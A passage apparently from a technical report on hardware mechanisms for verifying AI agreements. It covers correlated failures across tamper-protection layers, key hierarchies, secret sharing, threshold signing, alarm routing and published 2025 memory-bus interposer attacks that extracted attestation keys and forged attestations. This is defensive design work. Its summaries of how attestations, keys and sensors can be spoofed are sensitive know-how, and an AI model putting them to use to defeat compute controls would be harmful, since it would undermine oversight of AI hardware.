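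AI hardware has no comparable record, and using the figure for pumps would be a mistake because attackers study security devices to find one fault that defeats all of them, which nobody does with pumps. Any value of β for tamper protection is therefore a guess, and 1% would be optimistic.

Designers don't need to guess β for shared causes they already know about. Ma and colleagues point out that when one digital controller operates several reactor components, analysts typically model that dependence explicitly instead of folding it into a general factor. A root key shared by all three layers should be treated the same way. If the operator has a 0.05 probability of extracting it, the combined figure can't be lower than 0.05.

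### The same attacker at every layer

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts, keys or suppliers, because they all face the same attacker. Suppose 90% of attackers are weak and defeat any given layer with probability 0.02, while 10% are strong and defeat it with probability 0.82. For each type of attacker, the three layers fail independently.

| Illustrative probabilities | Weak attacker | Strong attacker | Average over all attackers |
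| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defeats a given layer | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Defeats all three | 0.000008 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

Each layer still fails one time in ten on average, so testing each one separately would give the same result as before. But the combined failure rate is 55 times what the product rule gives, and 550 times against the strong attacker.

A verifier usually faces a single operator, so the 90% and 10% describe the verifier's uncertainty about how capable that operator is. A breach of one layer would strongly suggest that the operator is the capable kind. The average of 0.055 is also a poor guide to whether the system is good enough. If the agreement is mainly meant to constrain a state with a chip laboratory, the relevant number is 0.55.

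Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general form of this argument, which they took from research on software reliability. They consider two programs, A and B, that watch a network for intrusions. A misses a particular attack x with probability θ_A(x), and its average over all attacks is Q_A. The probability that both programs miss the next attack is

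Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. If we apply the formula to attackers instead of attacks, any two layers in the table have a product of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.058, which is nearly six times as large. The table's numbers are invented, but Littlewood and Strigini report that the covariance was also much larger than the product in some experiments where separate teams wrote several versions of the same program. The combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions, but less reliable than independence would imply.

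Covariance can also be negative, in which case two layers protect better together than they would if they failed independently. Designers can aim for this by making each layer especially strong against the attackers most likely to get through the others. Suppose half of all attackers have a laboratory and half rely on bribery. One layer fails with probability 0.19 against the laboratory and 0.01 against bribery, and another has these figures reversed. Each layer fails with probability 0.1 on average. If their failures are independent within each type of attacker, both layers fail with probability 0.0019, compared with 0.01 if they were independent overall. Even if nothing is known about how failures are related within each type, the upper bound on the probability that both fail drops from 0.1 to 0.01, because each type of attacker faces one layer that fails only 1% of the time.

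The two layers with the best individual scores may therefore not make the best pair. Layers also need testing against each type of attacker separately, since an average score hides how well a layer resists each one. The method is limited against a large state, which can have both the laboratory and the money for bribes, because combining layers doesn't make such an attacker weak at either kind of attack.

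Security specialists often object to putting probabilities on deliberate attacks, because the attacker knows what it is going to do and so nothing about the attack is random. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender doesn't know, and that the probability measures the strength of the defender's belief. They concede that extrapolating from statistics is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one. The conclusion that reducing shared failures should come before adding a layer holds over a wide range of guesses, while a specific failure rate, such as one in a thousand, depends on all of them.

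### Counting the attacker's costs

The same analysis can be done in money, which may be easier to estimate. An attacker pays once for research, tools and skilled people, and then pays for the work on each chip. The one-off costs add up across the layers, except that the attacker pays only once for a tool or skill that works on several layers.

A class break cuts the cost of defeating a layer on each chip to almost nothing, so the cost of finding the flaw is spread over the whole fleet. In the illustrative table below, learning to defeat each layer costs $10 million, and defeating it then costs $20,000 per chip.

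| Situation | One-off cost | Cost per chip | Total for 1 chip | Total for 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each layer needs its own tools and skills | $30 million | $60,000 | $30 million | $630 million |
| The same tools and skills work on all three | $10 million | $60,000 | $10 million | $610 million |
| A class break in the package only | $30 million | $40,000 | $30 million | $430 million |
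| One class break defeats all three layers | $10 million | Almost nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

Shared tools save two thirds of the cost for someone stealing model weights, who needs only one device, but they make little difference to an operator who wants to alter 10,000 chips. That operator gains most from a flaw that opens every layer, which lowers the cost to $1,000 per chip. A class break in only one layer helps less, because the operator still has to get through the other two by hand on all 10,000 chips. This favors crude physical measures such as seals, since even an attacker who finds a quick way to defeat a particular seal still has to visit each one.

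The attacker may not even have to pay to find a vulnerability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several cases in which researchers with small budgets broke the hardware security of large companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component for storing keys, despite its high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024.

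The defender's costs can be far larger. A manufacturer can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but usually can't fix a silicon flaw after the chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Four million is roughly the number of data-center GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone.

One precaution is to use several designs across the fleet. If 10,000 chips are split evenly among four designs, a class break in one design exposes 2,500 chips. But this variety has a drawback when one chip is enough to steal model weights, because the thief can pick the weakest of the four designs. Placing two different designs in sequence avoids this problem, because the thief has to get through the stronger one too.

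### Ten thousand copies of one lock

A proposal for the chip itself illustrates the difference between copies and diversity. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as addition or data routing, and performs it only while it has a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer returns a license signed for that number, and the block checks the signature. When the allowance runs out, the function stops.

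A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual imbalance in security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

Each additional copy of the block makes the chip harder to unlock for an attacker who edits circuits by hand. Suppose the attacker has to alter 1,000 blocks and succeeds at each with probability 0.99. The chance of altering all of them successfully is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. But suppose there is also a 0.05 probability that the attacker finds a flaw in the block's design that lets any block accept a false license. The chip's overall chance of being unlocked is then about 0.05, and remains so even with a million blocks, because they all share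 the flaw.

Littlewood and Strigini make the same distinction with the internet's 13 root name servers, the machines at the top of the system that translates web names into addresses. Attacking all 13 takes about 13 times the work of attacking one if the attacker has to guess a separate password for each, but hardly any more work if the attacker finds a defect they all share.

Petrie anticipates the problem and proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. The main design uses public-key signatures, so the chip stores no secret for an attacker to read, but a breakthrough against the signature algorithm would defeat it. A second kind uses secret keys shared with the authorizer. It would survive that breakthrough, though an attacker might extract the keys. Other variants replace the random number with a permanent counter, or use no cryptography and instead reveal a few bits of a long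 stored secret with each license. A chip with any large group of blocks still locked would compute nonsense, so the attacker has to find a way past each kind.

Real diversity is hard to achieve even here. The blocks with counters need a high-voltage source to record each license, and several blocks would probably share one, so an attacker might disable them together. Someone who steals the authorizer's keys can issue licenses without attacking the chip. One factory also makes every kind of block, so Petrie wants auditors to check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

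Ansari compares this scheme with flexHEG's single processor, which is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure. The scattered blocks are redundant but have no single boundary around them. Enclosing them would combine redundancy with a boundary, and Petrie lists enclosures among the possible additions. An attacker would then need to get through the enclosure and make thousands of edits, though stolen authorization keys would still bypass both protections.

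### Are the layers independent?

Baker and colleagues are among the more optimistic about combining protections. They propose verifying AI agreements through six "largely independent" approaches: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They call these approaches layers, though the approaches are sources of evidence rather than nested boundaries. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself if fully implemented.

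The argument for treating the layers as independent is that they rely on different things. Features built into a chip are only as trustworthy as the chip, whereas taps and sensors are separate devices that verifiers can help design and inspect, and whistleblowing depends on people. An operator who breaks a chip's start-up checks would still have to explain why the chip's power use doesn't match the declared work, and keep the engineers from reporting the tampering. Some protections also make others harder to defeat. Baker and colleagues suggest, for instance, that tamper-evident cameras could counter physical attacks on the chips' own security features.

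But their own design gives reasons for caution. The approaches based on taps and on sensors both run backup tests of AI models on separate trusted chips, so an operator who corrupted those chips could undermine both. To be trustworthy, taps and sensors also need much the same things: vetted designs, manufacturing that both sides accept, and enclosures that show tampering. They acknowledge that locking chips to refuse forbidden work is only a partial backup for other ways of dealing with hidden data centers, because somebody must first find chip factories and perhaps older clusters by other means. A state that confines a violation to a few loyal people also has a good chance of defeating both whistleblower programs and interviews.

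The technical approaches probably differ a lot from the human ones, but less from each other. Until somebody has attacked all six together, it would be safer to treat them as two or three independent lines of evidence. This matters because most chip, server and facility protections are technical. A protected channel for the operator's own engineers to report tampering may add more than another enclosure, since very little of what defeats an enclosure would also stop an engineer from reporting it.

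Protections also back each other up only when they do the same job. Baker and colleagues divide verification into several tasks, such as checking declared work and finding undeclared data centers, and observe that a cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. Having five ways to check declared work therefore doesn't make up for a poor search for hidden chips.

### Can more protection make things worse?

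After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US nuclear sites came under pressure to hire more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure for three reasons: more components create more chances of an error that brings down the whole system, people make less effort when they know others are on duty, and people who feel safe take risks that cancel out the gain.

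Aircraft engines illustrate the first danger. An extra engine helps if another stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Tamper protection can involve the same trade-off, because each new device brings its own firmware, network connection and technicians. Suppose that each layer fails independently with probability 0.1 and also adds a 0.001 probability of creating a way around all the others. The combined risk is about 0.012 with two layers, 0.004 with three, 0.0041 with four and 0.005 with five, so three layers give the lowest risk.

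Companies can shirk just as guards can. AMD responded to the optical attack on its older chips by pointing customers who need more protection toward enclosures. That division of labor is sensible if the customer buys the enclosure and the enclosure's maker isn't relying on the chip to resist an attacker who gets inside.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another but argues that whether to hire more depends on how strong the effect is, and nobody had public data on that. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is then most effective with two guards, at about 84%, and useless with six. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines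 slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

A larger guard force can also reduce the danger from insiders. It can require two people to be present for any critical task, and one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five. Bunn would settle the question with exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. He also objects to measuring effectiveness without specifying the threat, since a force that can beat three attackers may lose badly to ten. The two-attacker example above shows the same problem, since the average of 0.1 describes neither attacker.

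*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) cites two other objections to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan overstated the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard is a redundant component, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. Ghaffarzadegan then tested the three mechanisms in a simulation. In it, infiltrators among the guards could make security fall as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators.

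The simulation is evidence about the logic of the argument more than about real guard forces. Much of the decline follows from Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, and that infiltration becomes easier as a result. For AI hardware, this implies expanding vetting and supervision along with the protections, and asking what each new device would let an attacker do if it were compromised. Sagan's argument is only a weak reason to rely on a single safeguard, though it does give good reason to distrust a long list of them.

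### A checklist of shared causes

Analysts can look for common causes by taking each pair of layers and asking what would defeat both. Each cause they find belongs in the calculation as a separate term, before they multiply the layers' individual probabilities. If an operator has a 0.02 probability of corrupting a supplier common to all three layers and a 0.03 probability of stealing a key they share, and either would defeat all three, those two causes alone put the combined probability at about 0.05, and improving the individual layers will not lower it.

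| Shared cause | How it can defeat several layers | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | One company builds the same weakness into chips, enclosures and cameras | Who made or assembled parts for more than one layer, and which government has power over them |
| Design | Devices in different layers run the same code or use the same sensor circuit | Common firmware, software libraries and chip designs, including those under different brand names |
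| Key | One stolen key lets the operator forge reports from every layer | Whether keys that look separate come from the same root |
| Power | One outage or disturbance stops several sensors | Common supplies, batteries of the same type, and what each device does when power returns |
| Staff | One technician can enter the hall, open the server and replace the package | The combined access of each person and each contractor |
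| Inspector | One inspector who takes a bribe or misses a trick approves every layer | Whether different people, using different methods, examine each layer |
| Test team | One team overlooks the same kind of attack everywhere | Whether anyone with different skills has tried to defeat the layers |

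## Dividing keys among the layers

Most of what a verifier learns from the three layers arrives as signed messages, so the number of real defenses in a design depends on who holds which keys and how much each key unlocks.

### From the manufacturer's key to the session key

A verifier can check that a signature matches a public key, but it also needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine chip. That evidence is a certificate, which contains the chip's public key and is signed by a party the verifier already trusts. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of certificates for Intel's server processors. Intel holds the top key and uses it to certify a device key, which each processor derives from secrets in its own silicon. The device key certifies an attestation key, which signs the statements that a remote verifier reads.

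Session keys sit below these and temporarily encrypt the traffic of a single job. In the cluster design by Petrie and Aarne, the processor that guards each accelerator generates a random session key and sends it, encrypted, to the devices approved to receive that accelerator's data. AI jobs often send the same data to many chips at once, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one recipient can therefore read whatever its senders transmit and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign their traffic with their private keys, which would limit forgery but not eavesdropping.

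| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session key | Read or forge one sender's traffic until the key changes | One chip, for one job |
| Accelerator's device key | Sign false attestations in that chip's name | One chip |
| Host processor's device key | Sign false statements about the software that manages the accelerators | One server |
| A secret stored on every device | Read everything that the secret protects | The whole fleet |
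| Manufacturer's signing key | Certify devices that don't exist; if the same key signs firmware, run altered code on real ones | The whole fleet |

A stolen device key can do more harm than the table suggests, because the thief can copy it to any number of machines, each of which will identify itself as the same chip. A verifier can catch this only if it detects the same chip identity in two places, or reporting more work than one chip can do.

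The manufacturer's signing key can stay in a vault, but a secret that every device needs is only as safe as the worst-protected device. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *TEE.fail* on Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all share one master key. They obtained that key by attacking a single computer.

### Three layers under one signing key

Giving the chip, the lid sensor and the hall camera separate device keys removes the shared root key described earlier, but the layers can still depend on a common key. If one company's signing key certifies all three devices, anyone who holds it can fake all three without stealing a device key. They can generate three new keys on a laptop, certify them as a chip, a sensor and a camera, and send the verifier valid reports from hardware that doesn't exist. A developer who means to encrypt model weights for a certified chip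 could end up encrypting them to a key on the laptop.

The three layers act as a single layer against anyone who holds the signing key, and that layer is as strong as the protection around the key. The holder could be the manufacturer, a government that can give the manufacturer orders, or a thief.

The remedy is to have different parties certify different layers, and to accept a report only if every layer's certificate is valid. The chip's maker could certify the chip, another company could certify the server's enclosure, and the verifier could certify its own sensors in the hall. If each signing key has a 0.02 probability of being stolen (an illustrative figure), the probability that an attacker can sign for every layer is 0.02 with one shared key and 0.000008 with three keys, provided the thefts are independent. The gain disappears if all three keys are stored in the same vendor's key-storage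 product.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest a way to check the manufacturer. Normally the manufacturer supplies the list of genuine devices' public keys. Under an international agreement, each party that monitors production could publish its own list, and anyone could compare them. A fictitious chip would be missing from the other lists even if it had the manufacturer's genuine signature.

Even with separate signing keys, a layer can depend on protection that it never checks, and accurate statements from two layers can come from two different machines. Attacks published in 2025 exploited both gaps.

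### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Trusted execution environments in server processors encrypt the data they keep in memory. Three academic attacks in 2025 got around this protection with an interposer, a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. WireTap used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM needed less than $50 of equipment (The Hacker News, 2025). TEE.fail extended the WireTap work to newer servers, again for under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

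| Attack | Equipment | Access | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | An attestation key from Intel's SGX environment |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Physical access to the motherboard | Secrets from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines; signing keys from inside an AMD-protected virtual machine |

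The most important result for AI is that Chuang and colleagues could use forged Intel attestations to present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A user would have seen valid attestations while the GPU work ran without protection. The attack did not require opening the accelerator, because the link between its attestation and the server depended on a weaker chip in the same server.

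An operator can easily get physical access. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack, lists data-center maintenance staff as one route to that access and says the attack can leave no trace. An inspector who examines the processor afterwards may therefore find nothing, and the only evidence could be a broken seal on the server's lid or a camera recording of someone opening it.

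Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM by calling physical attacks out of scope, according to another report in The Hacker News (2025). Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained that position after the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation.

A fix for existing processors looks unlikely. The weakness exists because server chips gave up some protections in their memory encryption so that it could cover up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated an update can't change this on current processors. In *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), Sakurai concluded that waiting for robust hardware fixes was unrealistic, and noted that an older consumer version, which resisted this kind of attack, had been discontinued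 partly because of its performance.

The vendors' position makes sense for a cloud customer whose provider guards the building. The chip layer handles software attacks and leaves physical ones to the facility. But the attestation doesn't show whether the machine is in a guarded facility. *Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, a blockchain company that relies on these processors, points out that the attestation looks identical whether the machine is in a large cloud data center or a garage.

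A guarded building would not stop every theft of keys, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys.

### Proof of Cloud

One response is to have the infrastructure provider vouch for the machine. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple version of this in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, before TEE.fail appeared. Each processor has a unique identifier, so a cloud provider could publish a list of identifiers for the processors in its data centers, and a user could check whether the identifier in an attestation is on the list.

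*Proof of Cloud*, which first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in 2026, does more. It binds the processor's attestation to a second identity in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component in the server. The infrastructure provider certifies the TPM, so the evidence now has two roots of trust, one with the processor's maker and one with whoever runs the building. The full version works in four steps:

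1. When the server starts, it records a fingerprint of its firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) in the TPM.
2. The server creates a second attestation key and locks it to those fingerprints, so that the key works only if the approved software is running. The TPM signs this key, which links it to the provider's certificate.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a fingerprint of the second key into its own attestation, which the processor signs.
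4. The verifier sends a fresh random number and gets back two signed statements, one from each root. It checks that both include the number, that each certificate leads to the right root, that the key in one matches the fingerprint in the other, and that the two agree about the software.

The steps are meant to stop an attacker from running the virtual machine on their own hardware while forwarding TPM requests to an uncompromised machine in the cloud. Both statements would be genuine, but they would describe different computers. Comparing software fingerprints wouldn't reveal this, because two servers running the same software produce the same fingerprints. The provider's certificate identifies the machine, and the link in the third step shows that both statements describe it.

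Rezabek and colleagues prove mathematically that an attacker who controls all the software on the host gains no advantage against the real protocol over what they would have against an imaginary processor that can always report its location truthfully. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or forges its signatures. This is a serious limitation after TEE.fail, because someone with an extracted Intel key can forge the processor's half of the evidence. The verifier should therefore also check the processor's identifier against a list that the provider has signed.

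The prototype ran on Google Cloud, then the only large provider that offered all the features Intel's environment needed. Getting a statement took about 0.55 seconds from a hardware TPM and about 0.3 seconds from a software version. The comparison took another 0.2 seconds. The processor's own attestation took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud but 1.1 seconds on a local server. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds, while adding up the slowest measurements gives just under two seconds. Either delay would be acceptable for a check at the start of a session.

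The assumption about the provider is the weak point for AI verification. Rezabek and colleagues trust the provider to protect the hardware and issue honest certificates because it would lose more in reputation and revenue if caught tampering than it could gain. That is plausible for a cloud company that rents machines to strangers. The assumption fails when the operator is the adversary, because the operator then issues the second identity itself, leaving one root of trust instead of two. Even with an honest provider, Flashbots acknowledges that a stolen machine may keep its valid identity for a while.

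Two cheaper schemes have the same limitation. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) write that the statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Sakurai does something similar for processors from several makers, and each check takes about 5 milliseconds, but its threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines.

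The method can still be useful if somebody other than the operator signs. Intel's format allows the signer and the owner to be different parties, so an inspector could sign for a server after examining it and sealing its lid. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, has a registry that comes closer to what a treaty would need. According to Sakurai, members record where each processor is, some of the evidence comes from members who see the machine in person, and additions require a majority vote. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a certifying authority could vouch for privately run hardware using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records, much as Apple's certificate process does for its own servers. In each case, the reliability of the second identity depends on the inspections behind it.

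### Keys that depend on the enclosure

An enclosure-derived key changes if someone drills through the enclosure, so it ties a secret to the hardware's condition without waiting for an inspection. The amount of protection depends on what the key is used for.

An enclosure-derived key works well for signing. The verifier records the matching public key when the enclosure is closed, and afterwards accepts only statements signed with the enclosure's key. Someone who breaks in may still be able to run the chip, but can no longer pass it off as untouched. Every enclosure has a different key, so opening one does not help an attacker with another. However, every authorized repair that replaces the enclosure requires a new registration, and an operator could try to register an enclosure that already contains an implant.

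Using the key to encrypt the chip's firmware is less reliable because of the class break described earlier. Each enclosure has its own key, but all the keys encrypt the same firmware, so an attacker with one decrypted copy can use it to get every chip they open working again. Better encryption would not help, since the attacker would no longer need to decrypt anything.

A designer could instead lock up something that differs from chip to chip. Petrie and Aarne mention the finely tuned settings that an accelerator needs to run properly. An attacker would then need each chip's settings, although a leak of the manufacturer's tuning procedure would again unlock all the chips.

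Any such key is also exposed while the device uses it. Petrie and Aarne point out that the key has to travel along wires and sit in the chip's registers, where laboratory instruments might read it. Generating many different keys from the enclosure doesn't solve this by itself, because data encrypted with one key needs that same key each time it is read. They suggest laying out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the structure that produces the key.

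### Splitting a key three ways

Secret sharing divides a key into pieces, called shares, and sets how many of them are needed to rebuild it. An attacker with too few shares learns nothing about the key. Each layer could hold one share, so breaking into a single layer would not be enough to rebuild the key.

A secret can be split into three shares so that any two recover it. For example, a secret of 7 can be the starting height of the line y = 7 + 3x, where the slope, 3, is random and only the remainder after dividing each height by 11 is kept. The shares are the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, which have heights 10, 2 and 5. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. One point alone is consistent with every possible starting height, so it reveals nothing about the secret. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers. Requiring all three shares is simpler, because two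 can be random numbers and the third is whatever must be added to them to give the secret.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.1 probability of obtaining each layer's share, and that the shares are compromised independently. If the key needs all three, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If any two are enough, the probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

which is 28 times higher. Accidents push the other way. Let each share have a 0.01 probability of being lost through a fault or a false alarm. When all three are needed, losing any one locks the owner out, with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. When any two are enough, the owner is locked out only if at least two are lost, which has a probability of about 0.03%. For 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, with one key per server, that is the difference between 37 locked servers and probably none.

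| Shares needed (illustrative) | Attacker gets the key | Owner is locked out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One undivided key in one layer | 0.1 | 1% |
| All three | 0.001 | 3% |
| Any two | 0.028 | 0.03% |
| The facility's share and either of the others | 0.019 | 1% |

Under the any-two rule, an operator that takes a server to a laboratory takes enough shares with it, because the package is inside the server and together they hold two of the three shares. The rule in the last row of the table prevents this by making the facility's share compulsory. It has a higher lock-out rate than the any-two rule, but the verifier can keep a backup of the facility's share and replace it if it is lost.

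The facility's key share helps only if the operator doesn't hold it, so it must be in a device that the verifier controls, in the hall or elsewhere. The verifier can then stop the hardware by withholding the share. An operator may refuse this arrangement unless the agreement limits when the verifier can do this.

The calculations also assume that the shares fail independently. A 0.02 probability that one attack, such as corrupting a common supplier, reveals all three would raise the attacker's chance of success to about 0.021 when all three shares are needed and 0.047 when any two are enough. Requiring the third share would then cut the risk by a little more than half, instead of by a factor of 28.

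Another limit of secret sharing is that the shares must be combined before the key can be used. If the chip combines them, an attacker who can read the chip while it runs gets the complete key and can ignore the other layers. Splitting the key therefore protects a server that is switched off, in transit or stolen much better than one that is running.

Signing can avoid this problem, because each layer can sign the report with its own complete key and the verifier can require two or three valid signatures. The probabilities are the same as before, but no key ever has to be assembled. Decrypting model weights is different because the chip must at some point hold the weights in a usable form, and an attacker who can read them there doesn't need the key.

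### Who can approve and who can cancel

The same threshold rule can apply to people. Petrie and Aarne propose that a protected device should accept a firmware update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The device checks each signature against its list of authorized signers and counts only one signature per party. Manufacturers could apply the same rule to device certificates, so that no single company or government could make a fake chip appear genuine.

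When an update needs approval from k of n parties, any k of them can approve a bad update, and any n − k + 1 can block a good one. With five parties and a threshold of three, each takes three parties. Raising the threshold to four means that approving a bad update takes four parties, but two are then enough to block an urgent security fix. Parties that answer to the same government, or store their keys in the same product, should count as one.

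Petrie and Aarne would vary the threshold with the stakes, for instance by requiring a larger majority to replace the whole system than to adjust a setting within an agreed range. They also allow an update to change the rules for later updates. This is useful if a party leaves the agreement, but it creates a way around the higher thresholds. If three signatures are enough to change the list of signers, they can eventually authorize any action. Changing the rules should therefore require at least as many signatures as the most restricted action.

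Cancelling a key matters as much as approving one. Intel's ownership statements have no built-in way to cancel an individual statement, and the tool that generates them sets a default lifetime of five years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and frequent renewal. They also note that an issuer can group statements under an intermediate certificate and cancel the whole group at once. If an operator removes a server at a random time during the five years, its statement will remain valid for another two and a half years on average. With monthly renewal, the average falls to about two weeks, if whoever renews the statement checks that the server is still there.

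Sakurai lets the organization that owns a machine cancel its certificate without waiting for the chip's maker, which is faster when the owner is honest. But an operator that has secretly moved a server to its laboratory will not report it, so in AI verification the verifier must also be able to cancel the certificate.

It would be sensible to make cancelling a chip easier than approving one, because a wrongly cancelled chip is idle for a few days, while a wrongly approved one may go undetected for years. For example, a single inspector could suspend one server, but suspending a whole data center would take several parties, so that a thief with one inspector's key couldn't shut down the fleet. How much evidence should trigger a cancellation depends on how the verifier revises its confidence after an incident.

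### Should an alarm in one layer erase keys in another?

If the server's enclosure detects an intrusion, the attacker's next target is probably the chip, so there is a good case for erasing the chip's keys at once. The case is weaker for alarms farther from the chip, because someone opening the wrong door in the data hall, for example, is only weak evidence of an attack on any particular chip.

False alarms also do more harm in layers farther from the chip. Suppose 1,250 servers hold eight chips each, and each server has a 1% chance of a false alarm a year. If an alarm erases only the keys inside that server, the operator loses the use of about 100 chips a year until the verifier can register them again. If a single false alarm at the facility erased every key in the hall, it would disable all 10,000 chips.

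One solution is to erase permanent keys only within the boundary that raised the alarm, and to suspend activity elsewhere in ways that are easy to undo.

| Where the alarm occurs | Inside that boundary | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package | Erase the chip's keys | Chips that shared session keys with it replace them |
| Server | Erase the keys of every chip inside | Other servers refuse its traffic; the verifier distrusts its signatures |
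| Facility | End current sessions; keep the device keys | The verifier must approve new sessions |

With secret sharing, the threshold determines whether erasing one share makes the key unavailable. Suppose the server erases its share after an alarm. If the key needs all three shares, the chip can't rebuild it until the verifier issues a replacement. If any two are enough, the chip can still rebuild it from the package and facility shares. The key then stays available after one false alarm, but also after one real intrusion, so a server that detects tampering should also signal the facility to withhold its share.

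Because the layers now depend on that message, an attacker who can block it prevents the response, and one who can forge it can disable hardware at will. The design is safer if the facility releases its share only after receiving a recent signed message that the server is intact. Blocking the messages then stops the key from being rebuilt. A chip already using the key must also erase it when the messages stop, or an attacker could keep the key available by leaving the power on.

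Erasure can also help an operator hide a violation. If the chip holds the only record of a forbidden training run, or the only key that can decrypt that record, the operator can set off the tamper alarm to destroy the evidence and make it look like an accident. The hardware should therefore regularly send the verifier signed fingerprints of its records, and store the records under a key that the alarm does not erase. The keys protecting model weights, by contrast, should be erased readily, because the developer has other copies of the weights and loses little from a false alarm.

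## Placing sensors and alarms

Erasing a key, withholding a share and rejecting a chip's signatures all depend on an alarm getting from a sensor to the person or device that acts on it. Sensors in different layers often share parts of that route, so an operator who controls a shared part may be able to defeat several layers without touching a sensor.

### From sensor to verifier

In a typical design, a wire connects a switch under the server's lid to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators run the server remotely. According to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026), nearly every enterprise server has one, with its own firmware, operating system and network address. The controller sends the switch's alarm over a management network to a logging server, which adds the time and forwards it to the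 verifier. The accelerator's status reports can take the same route. A camera in the hall has its own cable, but its images may end up on the same logging server, and the camera may share a power supply and a time source with everything else.

| Shared part | If it fails | If the operator controls it | Precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mains power | Sensors without batteries stop | An outage can cover an intrusion | Batteries; an explanation for every loss of power |
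| Batteries | Those of the same age run down together | A long outage drains them all | Regular reports of charge; staggered replacement |
| Clock | Nobody can match a lid opening to the footage | An intrusion can appear to fall within a repair | Numbered messages; a clock that the verifier controls |
| Management controller | No alarms leave the server | An open lid can appear closed | Sensors that sign their own messages |
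| Network | No messages leave the hall | Old messages can replace new ones | A second link; a fresh random number in each exchange |
| Logging server | Records from every layer stop | Records from every layer can disappear or change | Signed records; a second copy with the verifier |

A compromised controller can do less harm if it only relays sensor messages than if it writes them. A lid switch just changes a voltage, and the controller writes the report, so a compromised controller can keep reporting a closed lid indefinitely. If the sensor signs its messages with its own key, the controller can still delay or discard them but can't forge them. The verifier can then treat missing messages as an alarm.

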